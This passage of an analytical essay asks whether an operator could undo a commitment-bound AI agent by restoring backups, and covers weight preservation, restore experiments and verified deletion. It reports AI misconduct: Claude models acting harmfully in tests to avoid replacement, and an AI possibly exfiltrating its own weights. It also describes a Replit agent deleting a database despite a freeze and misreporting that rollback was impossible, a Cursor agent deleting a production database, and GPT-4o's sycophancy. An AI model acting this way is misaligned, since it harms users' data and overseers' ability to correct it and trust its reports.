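Operators keep older copies because they sometimes notice a fault late. Suppose a retrained agent starts quoting the wrong delivery dates and nobody notices for three weeks. Every recent backup then has the same fault, and only a copy from before the retraining helps. How far back the copies should go depends on how long a fault could go unnoticed. An agent that has altered its own weights is at risk of such faults, since the training that made it keep its promises may have changed other behavior too. A careful operator would therefore keep the earlier version for longer than usual, even with no intention of breaking the deal.

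Epoch AI notes that keeping spare copies in the memory of neighboring machines protects against individual hardware failures, but that fires, earthquakes and power outages call for checkpoints in remote storage. Many operators replicate important files across several regions for this reason. However, if someone deletes or corrupts a file at one site, replication may soon copy that mistake to the others.

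Write-once backups address this weakness. The operator sets a date when it stores a file, and the storage system refuses every request to alter or delete the file before then. Amazon's version, Object Lock, has a strict setting that binds even the account's most powerful user, who can remove the file early only by closing the entire account. Such backups are popular as a defense against ransomware gangs, who try to destroy a victim's backups before demanding money.

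Locked backups create a problem for the supplier and its client. If the supplier locked a backup for a year and the agent made a binding commitment a month later, the supplier can't delete the earlier version for another eleven months, even if it wants to.

### What it costs to keep a copy

At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a model with one trillion parameters take up two trillion bytes, or 2 TB. Amazon's standard storage lists at $0.023 per gigabyte per month. One copy therefore costs

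2,000 × $0.023 × 12 = $552 a year.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, also sells archive storage for data that customers rarely need. The cheapest class lists at $0.00099 per gigabyte per month, which lowers the cost to about $24 a year. Retrieving the file costs about another $5, before transfer charges, if the operator can wait up to two days. Even a full 15 TB checkpoint with optimizer state would cost only $4,140 a year in standard storage, or about $180 in the archive.

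Epoch AI cites a projection that training a frontier model will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. That sum would pay to store one standard copy of the weights for about 1.8 million years. A supplier that fine-tunes somebody else's model spends far less on training, but its model is probably smaller too, and an adapter takes up a tiny fraction of the space. Storage therefore adds almost nothing to *k*, the supplier's cost of restoring, and deleting the copy would save almost nothing.

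Unlike storing a model, keeping it in service ties up expensive processors. Anthropic says it retires models because the cost of keeping them publicly available grows roughly in proportion to the number it serves.

### What developers have promised

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers future models that Anthropic uses significantly in its own work. Its reasons were that some users value particular models, researchers want to study old ones, some Claude models had taken harmful actions in tests to avoid replacement, and models might conceivably have interests of their own. Anthropic called the promise a "small and low-cost first step", which fits the prices above. It also said that it wanted to be able to make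 past models available again.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and values the company wants its models to have, repeats the promise with an exception for extreme cases, such as a legal duty to delete the weights. It adds that Anthropic will try to preserve them even if the company ceases to exist.

On 5 January 2026, Claude Opus 3 became the first model to go through the full retirement process. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company kept the model available to all paying users of its chat service, and to developers on request. Anthropic does not promise to do this for every model, but the case shows that a developer can keep a retired model as usable as a current one.

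This policy has a drawback for a client. If the supplier's agent were a specially trained variant of a Claude model, the original would exist for as long as Anthropic does, and neither the agent nor the supplier could prevent that. But once the original was retired, the supplier couldn't run it without Anthropic, so the client would be relying partly on Anthropic's decisions about which models to serve.

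In *On model weight preservation*, Häggström argues that Anthropic should break its promise if a model already in use turns out to have extremely dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help build biological weapons, because thieves might steal the stored weights or the AI might smuggle them out itself. He adds that Anthropic shouldn't have made the promise if such a case is plausible. Anthropic's exception for extreme cases might cover this, although the only example Anthropic gives is a legal one.

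OpenAI has been less forthcoming. In January, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT the following month, but left it available to developers. It had already withdrawn the model once and brought it back. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* likewise states that the GPT-5.1 models removed from ChatGPT in March would remain available to developers. OpenAI still had the weights for these models, since it was still serving them. It is less clear what happens to the weights when developers lose access too.

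*下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), describes how the demands of GPT-4o's admirers shrank over time. They first wanted OpenAI to return the model to ChatGPT, then to publish its weights. In July 2026 a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked the company to at least promise publicly not to delete the weights. OpenAI had not responded by 11 October, twelve days before it was due to withdraw the earliest version of GPT-4o from developers.

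Neither OpenAI nor Google appears to have made a promise like Anthropic's, though users have asked both for something similar. *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, requests a clear policy on what happens to weights when a model retires. *Proposal*, a post on Google's forum, asks the company to release the weights of Gemini 2.5 for preservation. But a developer may well be keeping weights without having promised to.

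Even Anthropic's statements omit most of what a client would want to know, including how many copies exist, where they are, who can access them and how long Anthropic keeps intermediate checkpoints. Developers in general publish very little about this. Some of that secrecy is justified on security grounds, because a list of where the weights are stored would help a thief.

### Legal duties to keep copies

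Some operators have less choice about backups. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since 17 January 2025, requires them to have written policies setting out which data they back up and how often, depending on how critical the data are. Firms must also set recovery time and recovery point objectives for each function. When a firm restores data on its own systems, those systems must be physically and logically separate from the original ones. The Act doesn't mention model weights, but if a bank relied on an AI agent for a critical function, its backup policy would presumably have to cover the agent.

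American securities law has stricter requirements on permanence but a narrower scope. The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to keep certain records for set periods, commonly three or six years. The rule long required electronic records to be kept in a format that nobody could rewrite or erase. Since 2023, brokers have also been allowed to use a system that logs every change and can recreate the original record. The rule would cover many of an agent's messages to clients, but it places no general duty on brokers to keep the model that wrote them.

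Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be robust. It allows developers to achieve this through "technical redundancy solutions, which may include backup or fail-safe plans", so it permits backups but does not require them. The requirements were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by up to 16 months. An agent that sells goods to businesses would not normally count as high-risk anyway. The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation for ten years, but this duty does not cover the model itself.

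The supplier in the example probably has no legal duty to keep its agent's earlier version. A bank in the same position might have one, and then deleting the copy could break the rules, even if the bank had honestly offered to do it. Courts can also order a company to preserve data it would otherwise delete.

### When the backup is missing

Backups sometimes fail, even at organizations that should know how to maintain them. On 31 January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, accidentally deleted the contents of its main database. Staff discovered that night that none of GitLab's several methods for backing up and copying its data was working properly. The regular database backups had been failing because of a mismatch between software versions, and the mail system had rejected the warning messages. GitLab lost about six hours of data.

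In September 2025, a fire at a data center in Daejeon destroyed G-Drive, the South Korean government's storage system for civil servants' work files. The system held 858 TB and had no backup elsewhere. Officials said it was too large to back up.

The supplier's earlier version could be missing in the same way, but the Korean explanation wouldn't apply, because G-Drive held more than 400 times as much data as the weights of a one-trillion-parameter model. GitLab's case should also worry the client, because the company recovered most of its database from a snapshot that an engineer had made about six hours earlier for use in a test environment. That snapshot was not part of the backup plan, and a supplier that sincerely believes it has deleted every earlier version of its agent may have overlooked a similar copy.

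More importantly, losing backups doesn't make the agent's promise more credible if the client can't verify the loss. In the example from game theory, the client should prepay only if the probability *q* that the supplier will restore is below 0.4. If the supplier would restore whenever it could, the client would have to be more than 60% sure that every earlier copy was gone. If the client thinks that one supplier in twenty has lost all its copies, *q* is 0.95 and prepaying is worth −5.5. Announcing that its backups had failed wouldn't help the supplier, because a supplier with working backups could make the same announcement.

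The client should also want the supplier to be careful with its files. The client is paying for the bound version to handle the delivery, and if the supplier loses its only copy of that version while the client is waiting, it may have only an earlier version left to run.

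## Restoring an earlier version, and what a restore leaves in place

The supplier almost certainly still has the earlier version of its agent. The fourth premise of the argument against relying on the agent's promise is that restoring this version is easy and removes the binding. Whether that is true depends on which part of the agent contains the binding and what the agent has already done in the outside world.

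### Restoring an agent part by part

If the binding is in the weights, the supplier's engineers load the earlier release on a machine, run some tests and route requests to it. The earlier release predates the training that made the agent keep its promises, so the binding is gone entirely. The engineers can leave the memory store alone, in which case the restored agent still uses its current notes, including the one recording that the client has paid.

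A supplier that rents its model can restore an earlier version by changing a model name in its settings, as long as the provider still serves that version. The bound version may be harder to keep. According to OpenAI's schedule of model retirements, a fine-tuned model stops working when its base model retires, and from 6 January 2027 no customer will be able to start a new fine-tuning job on the self-service platform. A supplier that had bound its agent by fine-tuning it there could not then repeat the training on the replacement model.

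Instructions are easier to change than weights. An engineer can delete the sentence telling the agent to deliver at the agreed price, and the agent runs without it from the next call. The engineer doesn't need an old copy to do this.

Memory is messier to restore, because the vow is stored with the agent's other notes. If the supplier restores the whole store to the day before the vow, the agent also forgets the order and the payment. If the supplier deletes only the vow, the other notes it influenced remain.

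Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, tested how much such leftovers matter. The agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, started with a self-description that called for careful answers. Tallam replaced it with one that called for decisive answers, let the agent build up memories of users who rewarded speed and confidence, and then restored the original description but kept the memories. A second model scored how decisive the agent's answers were on five ambiguous tasks, such as what to do about a suspicious payment. The score rose from 2.0 to 7.0 under the new description and fell to 5.4 after the original returned, so about two thirds of the change survived. Tallam calls this a narrow proof of concept, and it used only one small model. It suggests that a vow could keep influencing an agent after somebody had deleted the words. But the client can't count on this, because the supplier could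 copy the order into a fresh memory store and discard the old one.

For a thorough restore, the operator also has to clear data stored elsewhere. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists the session history, unfinished writes to memory and temporary data on the server that runs the model. An operator in a hurry might miss some of these, but one who knows where to look can clear them all.

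A restored version can also be told what has happened since the checkpoint. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that returns an agent and its working environment to an earlier checkpoint, then adds notes from the abandoned run so that the agent doesn't repeat its mistakes. In this system the agent itself decides when to go back. An agent bound only by a vow in its conversation could therefore lose the vow without any action by the operator.

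A restore usually leaves credentials in place, so the earlier version pays from the same account and signs with the same key. Some snapshots contain credentials, though, and restoring one can bring back permissions that the agent has already used. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a single-use approval to delete one customer's data, let it do so, and restored it to the moment before. The agent held the approval again and had no memory of using it. Both attempts to reuse the approval succeeded when the simulated approval service checked only the signature, but the service refused them when it kept its own list of used approvals.

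### Getting around the bound version

A restore is only one of several ways to stop the bound version from deciding what happens to the client's order.

| Method | What the operator does | Does it need an earlier copy? | What happens to the bound version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring | Puts the earlier version back into service | Yes | It goes out of service but usually stays in storage |
| Editing | Retrains the bound version or changes its instructions | No | It loses the binding |
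| Rerouting | Sends some or all requests to another version | No, since any other model will do | It keeps running but handles fewer requests, or none |
| Running a copy alongside | Starts the earlier version next to the bound one | Yes | It keeps running and may still intend to deliver |

Editing is the biggest problem for a client who hopes that the supplier will delete its backups, because editing doesn't require a backup. If training can make an agent keep its promises, further training can make it ask for surcharges. This costs more than a restore and might damage other abilities, but a supplier that has just trained its agent has everything it needs to train it again. The supplier could also train another model to imitate the deleted version. When OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT, some users tried to build their own versions by training other models on its answers, as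 Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. A supplier with records of its old agent's conversations could do the same, and a rough imitation would be good enough to ask for surcharges.

Operators routinely choose which version of a model handles a query. GPT-5 launched with a component that reads each query and chooses which of two models will answer, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025). A supplier could send the client's test questions to the bound version and let the earlier version handle the order. If both versions run at once, the earlier one might sell the goods to a higher bidder while the bound one is still preparing to ship them.

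The supplier could also exploit the variation in a language model's answers, using only a snapshot of the bound version and no earlier one. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) warn that repeated restores turn one uncertain decision into many attempts. Suppose the bound version would ask for a surcharge in only 1% of runs. If the supplier restarts it 100 times from the same snapshot, the chance of getting at least one such request is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The supplier can then send the client only the answer it likes best.

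A restore can also be temporary. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, the documentation for a service that builds software with an AI agent, says that users who have gone back to an earlier checkpoint can go forward again, as long as they have changed nothing since. A supplier that keeps a separate file for each version doesn't have that restriction. It could restore the earlier version, collect the surcharge and return the bound version to service before the client's next inspection.

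### Undoing one change and keeping the rest

One experiment seems to contradict the premise that a restore removes what binds an agent to a commitment. In *EvoUndo*, Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave a language model 600 tasks that required it to modify the software around an agent, including its settings, tools and the order of its processing steps. The model also had to write a procedure for undoing each modification. For 197 of the 478 modifications that worked, the undo procedure failed a test of whether it would return the system to its previous state.

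The researchers applied each modification and its undo procedure in dozens of different starting conditions, and the procedure could use only what it had recorded beforehand. Most of the failures occurred because the available undo commands did not cover files or the order of processing steps. Even a program with privileged information about each case could repair only 48 of the 197 with the original commands. With a larger set, it could repair 191, and the language model itself repaired 180.

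These failures concern reversing a change step by step, which an operator without a saved copy would have to do. None involved weights, and none shows that a saved copy would fail. Sah and colleagues found that saved copies of the affected parts worked better than their own undo procedures when both had to undo one change while preserving others. When the other changes affected different parts of the system, the saved copies succeeded in all 300 cases and the undo procedures in 243. When they affected the same part, the copies succeeded in 159 cases and the procedures in 131.

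The last result matters to a supplier that wants to remove the binding but keep the improvements it has made since. Restoring the complete earlier version avoids the difficulty but discards those improvements, though a supplier that made no other changes loses nothing. The value of the discarded improvements is part of *k*, the cost of restoring, which will tend to rise the longer the bound version has been in service.

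### How long OpenAI took to restore GPT-4o

The best-documented restore of a large model is OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o in 2025. The company began releasing an update to the model in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company could see by Sunday that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

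At that time 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A supplier with one agent on a few machines has much less to coordinate and can restore the agent's working environment almost instantly. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that returns an agent's files and running programs to an earlier state in 1.86 milliseconds on average. Two existing systems took 425 and 644 milliseconds in the same tests. These times don't include loading different weights, which takes longer unless another machine already has them in memory.

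OpenAI later brought GPT-4o back a second time, after removing it from ChatGPT when GPT-5 launched on 7 August 2025. Thousands of users reportedly complained, and on 12 August OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that GPT-4o was available again to all paying users. He promised "plenty of notice" before any future withdrawal. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 with 15 days' notice, explaining that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

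Under OpenAI's schedule, developers can use two later versions of GPT-4o until 14 January 2027. The standard interface will then stop accepting requests for them, although some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity to keep using a retired model.

GPT-4o had not made any binding commitment, and OpenAI restored it to fix a fault and to please its customers. But the episode shows that an operator can reverse a change to a model's weights within a day, even at enormous scale, and can return a withdrawn model to service within a week. It is poor evidence about whether outsiders would notice a secret restore, because OpenAI announced both restores and a huge number of people were comparing the model's answers with those they were used to. A client who exchanges a few messages with a supplier's agent has far less to compare.

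### What the agent has already done

A restore changes the agent but leaves the outside world as it is. If the bound version has already shipped the goods, the supplier gains nothing by replacing it. If it has told the client the lowest price the supplier would accept, the client still knows that price. The agent's signature remains on the document, whether or not a court would enforce it. Only the recipient or a bank can send back a payment the agent has made. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory between sessions, notes that such effects often can't literally be undone because the agent doesn't own them.

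Computer scientists have long known this difficulty as the output commit problem. Language models make it worse, as Zheng and colleagues showed with a simulated bank. Banks and shops often recognize a repeated payment by its reference number. Ordinary software that crashes and tries again sends the same number, so the bank ignores the repeat. In the experiment, an agent made a payment and was then restored to a checkpoint from just before it. The agent paid again but made up a new reference number, so the bank accepted the second payment as new. This happened in all 10 runs with a restore and in none of the 10 without.

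That was a small test with a single model, though Zheng and colleagues also found reports of similar problems in 12 widely used agent frameworks. They propose logging irreversible actions outside the agent and having another model compare each new action with the log, but they haven't built this yet. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares several recovery systems and finds that all of them still need a separate way to handle actions that have already reached an outside service.

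In a larger study of the problem, Wu and colleagues ran 347 tasks on each of five agent systems, for a total of 1,735 runs. They then restored a randomly chosen checkpoint from each run and looked for five kinds of failure.

| Failure after a restore | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The checkpoint left out part of the agent's state that mattered | 67.2% |
| The restored parts came from different moments and contradicted each other | 28.2% |
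| The outside world had changed, so the agent's assumptions were out of date | 11.4% |
| The agent took a different path when it repeated its steps | 67.7% |
| The agent lost the record of something it had done outside | 2.3% |

The last figure is low mainly because few of the tasks had lasting effects outside the test environment. Wu and colleagues therefore set up 96 more tasks involving payments, messages and changes to online resources, and interrupted each one after the agent had acted but before it saved a record of the action. The restored agent failed in 90 of them, typically by repeating the action. When the agent instead saved the record first and was interrupted before acting, it failed in 93, because the record showed an action it hadn't taken.

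The first two failures never occurred in E2B, the one system whose snapshots capture an agent's entire working environment. So a full copy restores what is inside it, and problems arise when that no longer matches what is outside. If the supplier restored an old snapshot of the whole agent, the agent might ask the client to pay again or deny knowing about the order. The supplier can avoid most of this by restoring only the weights, so these failures add little to *k*.

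One attack in the same study closely resembles the client's situation. An agent removed malicious code from a project, and the cleaned project passed a security check. A restore then brought back the infected files but did not reset what the agent knew, so the agent released the infected project as verified. The check was genuine and its result accurate, but the result no longer applied to the files in use. Similarly, if a client inspects the bound version and the supplier then restores an earlier one, the client's inspection result no longer applies to the version in use.

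### A minute or six months

A restore can't reverse what the agent has already done, so it threatens the client only during the time at risk, which in the running example lasts from payment to delivery. The length of that wait greatly affects the threat to the client.

Suppose first that the supplier sells software licenses, and its agent sends the key within a minute of payment. The supplier can still cheat, but only if it already has an earlier version running and a routing rule that switches to it as soon as the money arrives. A supplier that was honest when the client paid has almost no time to change its mind and little reason to, since prices rarely move much in a minute.

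Now suppose the supplier sells machine parts, and the agent promises to deliver them in six months at today's price. Assume that the supplier will restore the earlier version only if the market price jumps, and that the chance of such a jump is 10% each month. The probability *q* of a restore before delivery is then

1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.47.

A *q* of 0.47 is above the client's limit of 0.4, and prepaying is worth 4 − 10 × 0.47, or about −0.7. With a six-month wait, the client should prepay only if the monthly risk is below about 8%. Over a single minute, the same monthly risk as before makes *q* roughly two in a million, and prepaying is worth almost the full 4. The agent, the supplier and the backup are the same in both cases, and only the length of the wait differs.

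A long wait also leaves time for the bound version to be withdrawn without anyone acting in bad faith. The supplier might find a fault and go back to the earlier version, as OpenAI did, or the model's provider might retire it. OpenAI normally promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialized variants, but it may withdraw preview models on as little as two weeks' notice. An agent built on a preview model could easily make a promise that falls due after the model is withdrawn.

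The client can shorten the time at risk by splitting the order. Suppose it pays for one sixth of the parts each month and waits for them to arrive before paying again. The most it can lose on a payment is then 1 instead of 6, although it would still lose the fixed price on the remaining parts if the supplier backed out. The supplier also has less to gain by breaking the deal. On one monthly delivery, it would make only 5/6 more than by keeping the deal, so a *k* of 0.84 is enough to protect the client, compared with a *k* above 5 for the whole order. This is true even in the last month, when the supplier has no further sales to lose. Splitting the order only works for goods that the supplier can deliver in parts.

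### When an agent is wrong about its operator's backups

A client might ask the agent whether its operator could restore an earlier version, but an incident in July 2025 suggests that the client could not rely on the answer. Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software companies, was testing Replit's agent when it reportedly deleted a live database after he had forbidden any changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes his later correction: "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work."

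Lemkin's own posts are the main source for these events, and nobody established why the agent gave the wrong answer. It may have made up the answer or had no information about the recovery tools. Either way, an agent inside a service can be wrong about what the service's operators can restore.

People can also mistake recoverable data for lost data. In April 2026 a coding agent took about nine seconds to delete the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that the cloud provider, Railway, at first indicated that it could recover neither the database nor any backups. Railway then restored the data, apparently in full.

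Providers often hold copies that their customers can't reach. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, when a user replaces a live database with a backup, the replaced data still exists, but only Replit's support staff can retrieve it. The supplier's agent could therefore tell the client in good faith that no earlier version exists, and the supplier could believe this too, while the provider still has a copy.

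## Showing that no earlier copy is left

The supplier could delete its backups, but it could still retrain the bound version. Deletion therefore only raises *k*, the cost of getting out of the deal, from almost nothing to the cost of retraining. This may be enough for a small order. If retraining costs the supplier 6 and breaking the deal gains it only 5, the agent's promise becomes worth relying on. But the client also has to believe that the supplier has deleted every backup, which is much harder to arrange than the deletion itself.

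### Proving that a file exists, and that it doesn't

A supplier could prove in seconds that it still had the earlier version. Suppose the client has a list of short digital fingerprints, one for each block of the file. The client asks for 500 randomly chosen blocks and checks each against its fingerprint. A supplier that had lost even 1% of the file would fail this test with probability 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. Cloud storage customers can use such tests to check that a company still holds their data.

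No series of questions to a supplier can establish that no earlier copy is left, because a supplier that keeps the file on a disk in a drawer can give exactly the same answers as one that has deleted it.

Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, use the example of a safe to explain the difficulty. Alice gives Bob a locked safe but not the key. If Bob returns the safe unopened, Alice knows that he can never read what is inside, even if he gets the key later. If she sends him an encrypted file instead, returning it doesn't prove this, because he may have kept an identical copy. *Enhanced Security of Public Key Encryption with Certified Deletion* (2025) calls certified deletion "simply impossible" in classical cryptography, which doesn't use quantum physics.

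Quantum physics avoids this problem, because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. In Broadbent and Islam's scheme, Alice encodes the encrypted message in a string of quantum particles. Some carry information that Bob would need to read the message, and others carry check values that only Alice knows. Bob can measure each particle in two ways, and measuring it in one way destroys what he could have learned from the other. To delete the message, he measures all the particles in the way that reveals the check values and sends Alice the results. If they match her check values, she knows that he has lost the information he needed to read the message.

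The scheme wouldn't help the supplier, because it protects a message that Bob has never been able to read, and the supplier has been running the earlier version in readable form for months. The original scheme also needs a new secret key for every message, at least as long as the message itself, according to *Hybrid Encryption with Certified Deletion in Preprocessing Model* (2026). For a model with one trillion parameters, that means a 2 TB key.

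An operator can bind itself to keep a model available by publishing the weights, but it has no comparable way to bind itself to be without a copy. Published weights are easy to copy, and the operator can't take them back because it can't find everyone who downloaded them. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026), which concerns privacy tests for trained models, treats weights as impossible to withdraw once released, even when the developer has shared them with only one known partner. OpenAI could have permanently settled the dispute with GPT-4o's admirers by publishing the model.

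### Erasing the copies that the supplier can find

Overwriting a disk, or shredding it in front of the client, shows at most that this disk no longer holds the earlier version. On a solid-state drive, the built-in controller determines where each write goes, so overwriting a file may leave the old data in an area that ordinary commands can't reach. NIST, the US standards agency, therefore distinguishes clearing a drive with ordinary commands, purging it so that a laboratory couldn't recover the data, and physically destroying it. A supplier that rents cloud storage can't destroy the disks, because it shares them with other customers and may not know which building they are in.

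The supplier can instead encrypt the copies and later destroy the key. Unlike overwriting, this makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once, including those the supplier has forgotten about. It also works on write-once backups that the supplier cannot delete.

The client then has to ask whether any copy of the key is left. A typical key is 32 bytes long, short enough to write on a business card, so a copy of it is far easier to hide than 2 TB of weights. The service that stores the key may also have backups. Amazon's key service waits at least 7 days before it deletes a key, and customers can cancel the deletion during that time. Destroying the key also leaves unencrypted copies readable, and every machine that ran the earlier version had one in its memory.

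### Filling a machine with random numbers

*Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) proposes a way for a device to prove that it has erased its own memory. The method is meant for small sensors that might contain malicious software. A checker sends the device enough random bits to fill its memory, and the device stores them and sends them back. Random bits can't be compressed, so a device that returns them all correctly had no room for anything else. The checker can then install a clean program.

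Sending everything back is slow, so Perito and Tsudik also designed a version in which the device returns only a short checksum. An ordinary checksum would be unsafe, because the device could compute it while the bits arrived and never store them. Their checksum therefore uses the last few bits to arrive as its key, so the device has to store all the bits before it can start computing. On a sensor with 644 kilobytes of memory, sending the random bits took about 59 seconds, and computing the fastest checksum took another 28.

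The proof assumes that the checker knows how much memory the device has, that nobody has modified the hardware, and that the device gets no outside help during the test. If the device could contact a second computer, that computer could store the random bits and answer in its place.

Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, weakened the last assumption. In their protocols, the checker asks for randomly chosen blocks of memory and times each answer. The device can be in contact with a helper, as long as the helper is too far away to answer in time. In one version, the checker sends a short starting value instead of the full amount of random data. The device uses this value to compute the data that fill its memory, with a method that makes recomputing a missing piece too slow.

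samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, applied this method to AI hardware for the engineering firm Amodo Design. The time limit was one millisecond, in which the processor could compute about 40,900 of the necessary steps. Recomputing a missing value took at least 65,536, so a machine that had kept other data in that space would answer late. Tests on Nvidia's H200 processors suggested that wiping the memory of one tray of its newer GB200 system would take about 43 minutes. If the tray also had 15 TB of disk storage, the wipe could take more than 24 hours, because disks slow down during long writes.

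Faster memory-erasure methods tend to prove less about how much was erased. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) compares several and finds that one with a formal proof of full erasure takes the most computation, while a faster one erases only a small fraction of the memory.

If the supplier agreed to such a test on every machine it owns, it would have to wipe them all at the same time. Otherwise, it could move the earlier version between machines to keep it from being erased. The test would also erase the bound version, so somebody would have to keep a copy elsewhere and reload it afterwards. The client could keep this copy if the supplier were willing to hand over its weights. If the supplier kept the copy, it would need a storage device outside the test, and that device could also hold the earlier version.

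The wipe also can't cover all of the memory, because the machine needs a minimal operating system to run it. The Amodo team hopes to keep the uncovered part below one gigabyte. A large model wouldn't fit in that space, but an adapter might. If the old agent consisted of an open-weight model and an adapter, the supplier could save the adapter there and download the model again. The key to an encrypted backup would fit even if an adapter didn't.

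A proof of secure erasure covers only the machines that take part in it, so it doesn't rule out a copy on a disk the client doesn't know about.

### Searching a whole company

Governments that might one day want to get rid of a dangerous AI model would face the same problem on a larger scale. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, calls the verifiable deletion of weights "an unsolved problem". Training alone spreads copies of a model across many chips and saves many checkpoints. Even if tamper-proof logs recorded everything, somebody might extract the weights by measuring the hardware's physical emissions, such as its power use, which would be much easier for the developer than for an outsider. Someone might also have moved a copy off-site before monitoring began.

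Barnett concludes that governments should prevent the training of such models, because they could not be sure of deleting them later. The supplier can't follow that advice, because its earlier version has already been in service. But it has to meet a much lower standard. One surviving copy of a catastrophically dangerous model could be a disaster, whereas the client should prepay as long as *q*, the probability of a restore, is below 0.4. Weak evidence of deletion might be enough if dishonest suppliers found it harder to produce than honest ones.

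The client could hire an auditor to examine the supplier's storage. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, gives the arithmetic for random checks. If a fraction *p* of the items are bad, *n* checks find at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

An auditor who checks 300 items at random and finds none bad can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of all the items are bad. This works well for the treaty violations Cankaya has in mind, which a cheating state would have to commit repeatedly, but badly for backups, because the supplier needs only one hidden copy. If the supplier has 10,000 storage volumes, 1% of them is 100 volumes, any of which could hold that copy. An auditor who examined 300 of the 10,000 at random would have a 3% chance of finding a single hidden copy, and would need to examine 9,500 for a 95% chance.

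Cankaya notes that an imperfect check can still deter cheating if the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds the expected gain. The supplier gains up to 5 by breaking the deal, so with a 3% chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed 5/0.03, or about 167. That is more than 40 times what the supplier earns from an honest sale.

A good auditor would compare the supplier's list of backups with its storage bills, deletion logs and cloud provider's records, and ask the engineers where else they had put the file. The auditor would probably find a forgotten copy this way, such as the test snapshot that saved GitLab's database, but would be less likely to find one that somebody had hidden. At the prices given earlier, storing a 2 TB model in Amazon's cheapest archive adds only about $2 to the monthly bill, and keeping it on a disk in a drawer adds nothing.

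Counting physical objects is much easier than showing that no earlier copy is left. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates counting the chips in a data center as highly feasible within a year. It also judges that chips are probably much easier to secure against theft than model weights.

An inventory is more convincing if it begins at the start of training. Cankaya's list of rules that states might agree on includes a duty to register a fingerprint of every checkpoint with at least one independent body. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes devices that record fingerprints of all data entering or leaving a data center by wire, so that an auditor can later demand to see the data behind any fingerprint. If both measures were in place from the start, an auditor would know which versions had existed and could investigate whether any had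 left the data center. But these are proposals for arms-control treaties, and an ordinary supplier is unlikely to have anything similar.

Some research on verified deletion has a different purpose. *Deletion You Can Check* (2026) is about "unlearning", which means removing the influence of particular training data from a model. Some of the tests it discusses compare the model before and after the change, so they require someone to have kept the earlier version.

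### Apple's blender

Apple has destroyed some of its power over its customers' data. Its iCloud Keychain service stores backups of their passwords, which a customer who has lost every device can recover with a short code. Anyone able to try all the possible codes would soon find the right one, so Apple keeps the keys needed to recover the passwords inside hardware security modules, tamper-resistant computers that allow only ten attempts. Apple could have got around this limit by installing new software on the modules, which required a set of administrative smart cards.

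*Behind the Scenes with iOS Security* (Krstić, 2016) describes how Apple gave up the ability to change the modules' software by destroying the cards used to approve it. Three organizations within the company kept the cards in different safes, sealed in tamper-evident bags. Before the modules went into service, members of all three met in a secure facility and checked the serial numbers on the cards and bags. They attested that the card carriers had been present when the cards were made, that nobody had made any others, and that the bags had stayed sealed. Then they put the cards through a blender. Afterwards they attested that all the cards were gone, that nobody had used them to approve any other software for the modules, and that they knew of no other way to change the software.

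Customers can't check any of this and have to take the word of Apple employees that no other cards existed. The procedure makes some kinds of cheating harder, since one dishonest employee could not have kept a working set of cards alone. It offers less protection against a company whose management had decided to deceive its customers.

*Does Apple's Cloud Key Vault Answer the Key Escrow Question?* (2016), by the computer scientist Steven Bellovin, nevertheless calls the blender simple, elegant and probably reliable. Bellovin worries more about flaws in the security modules, which might let someone steal the keys without Apple finding out.

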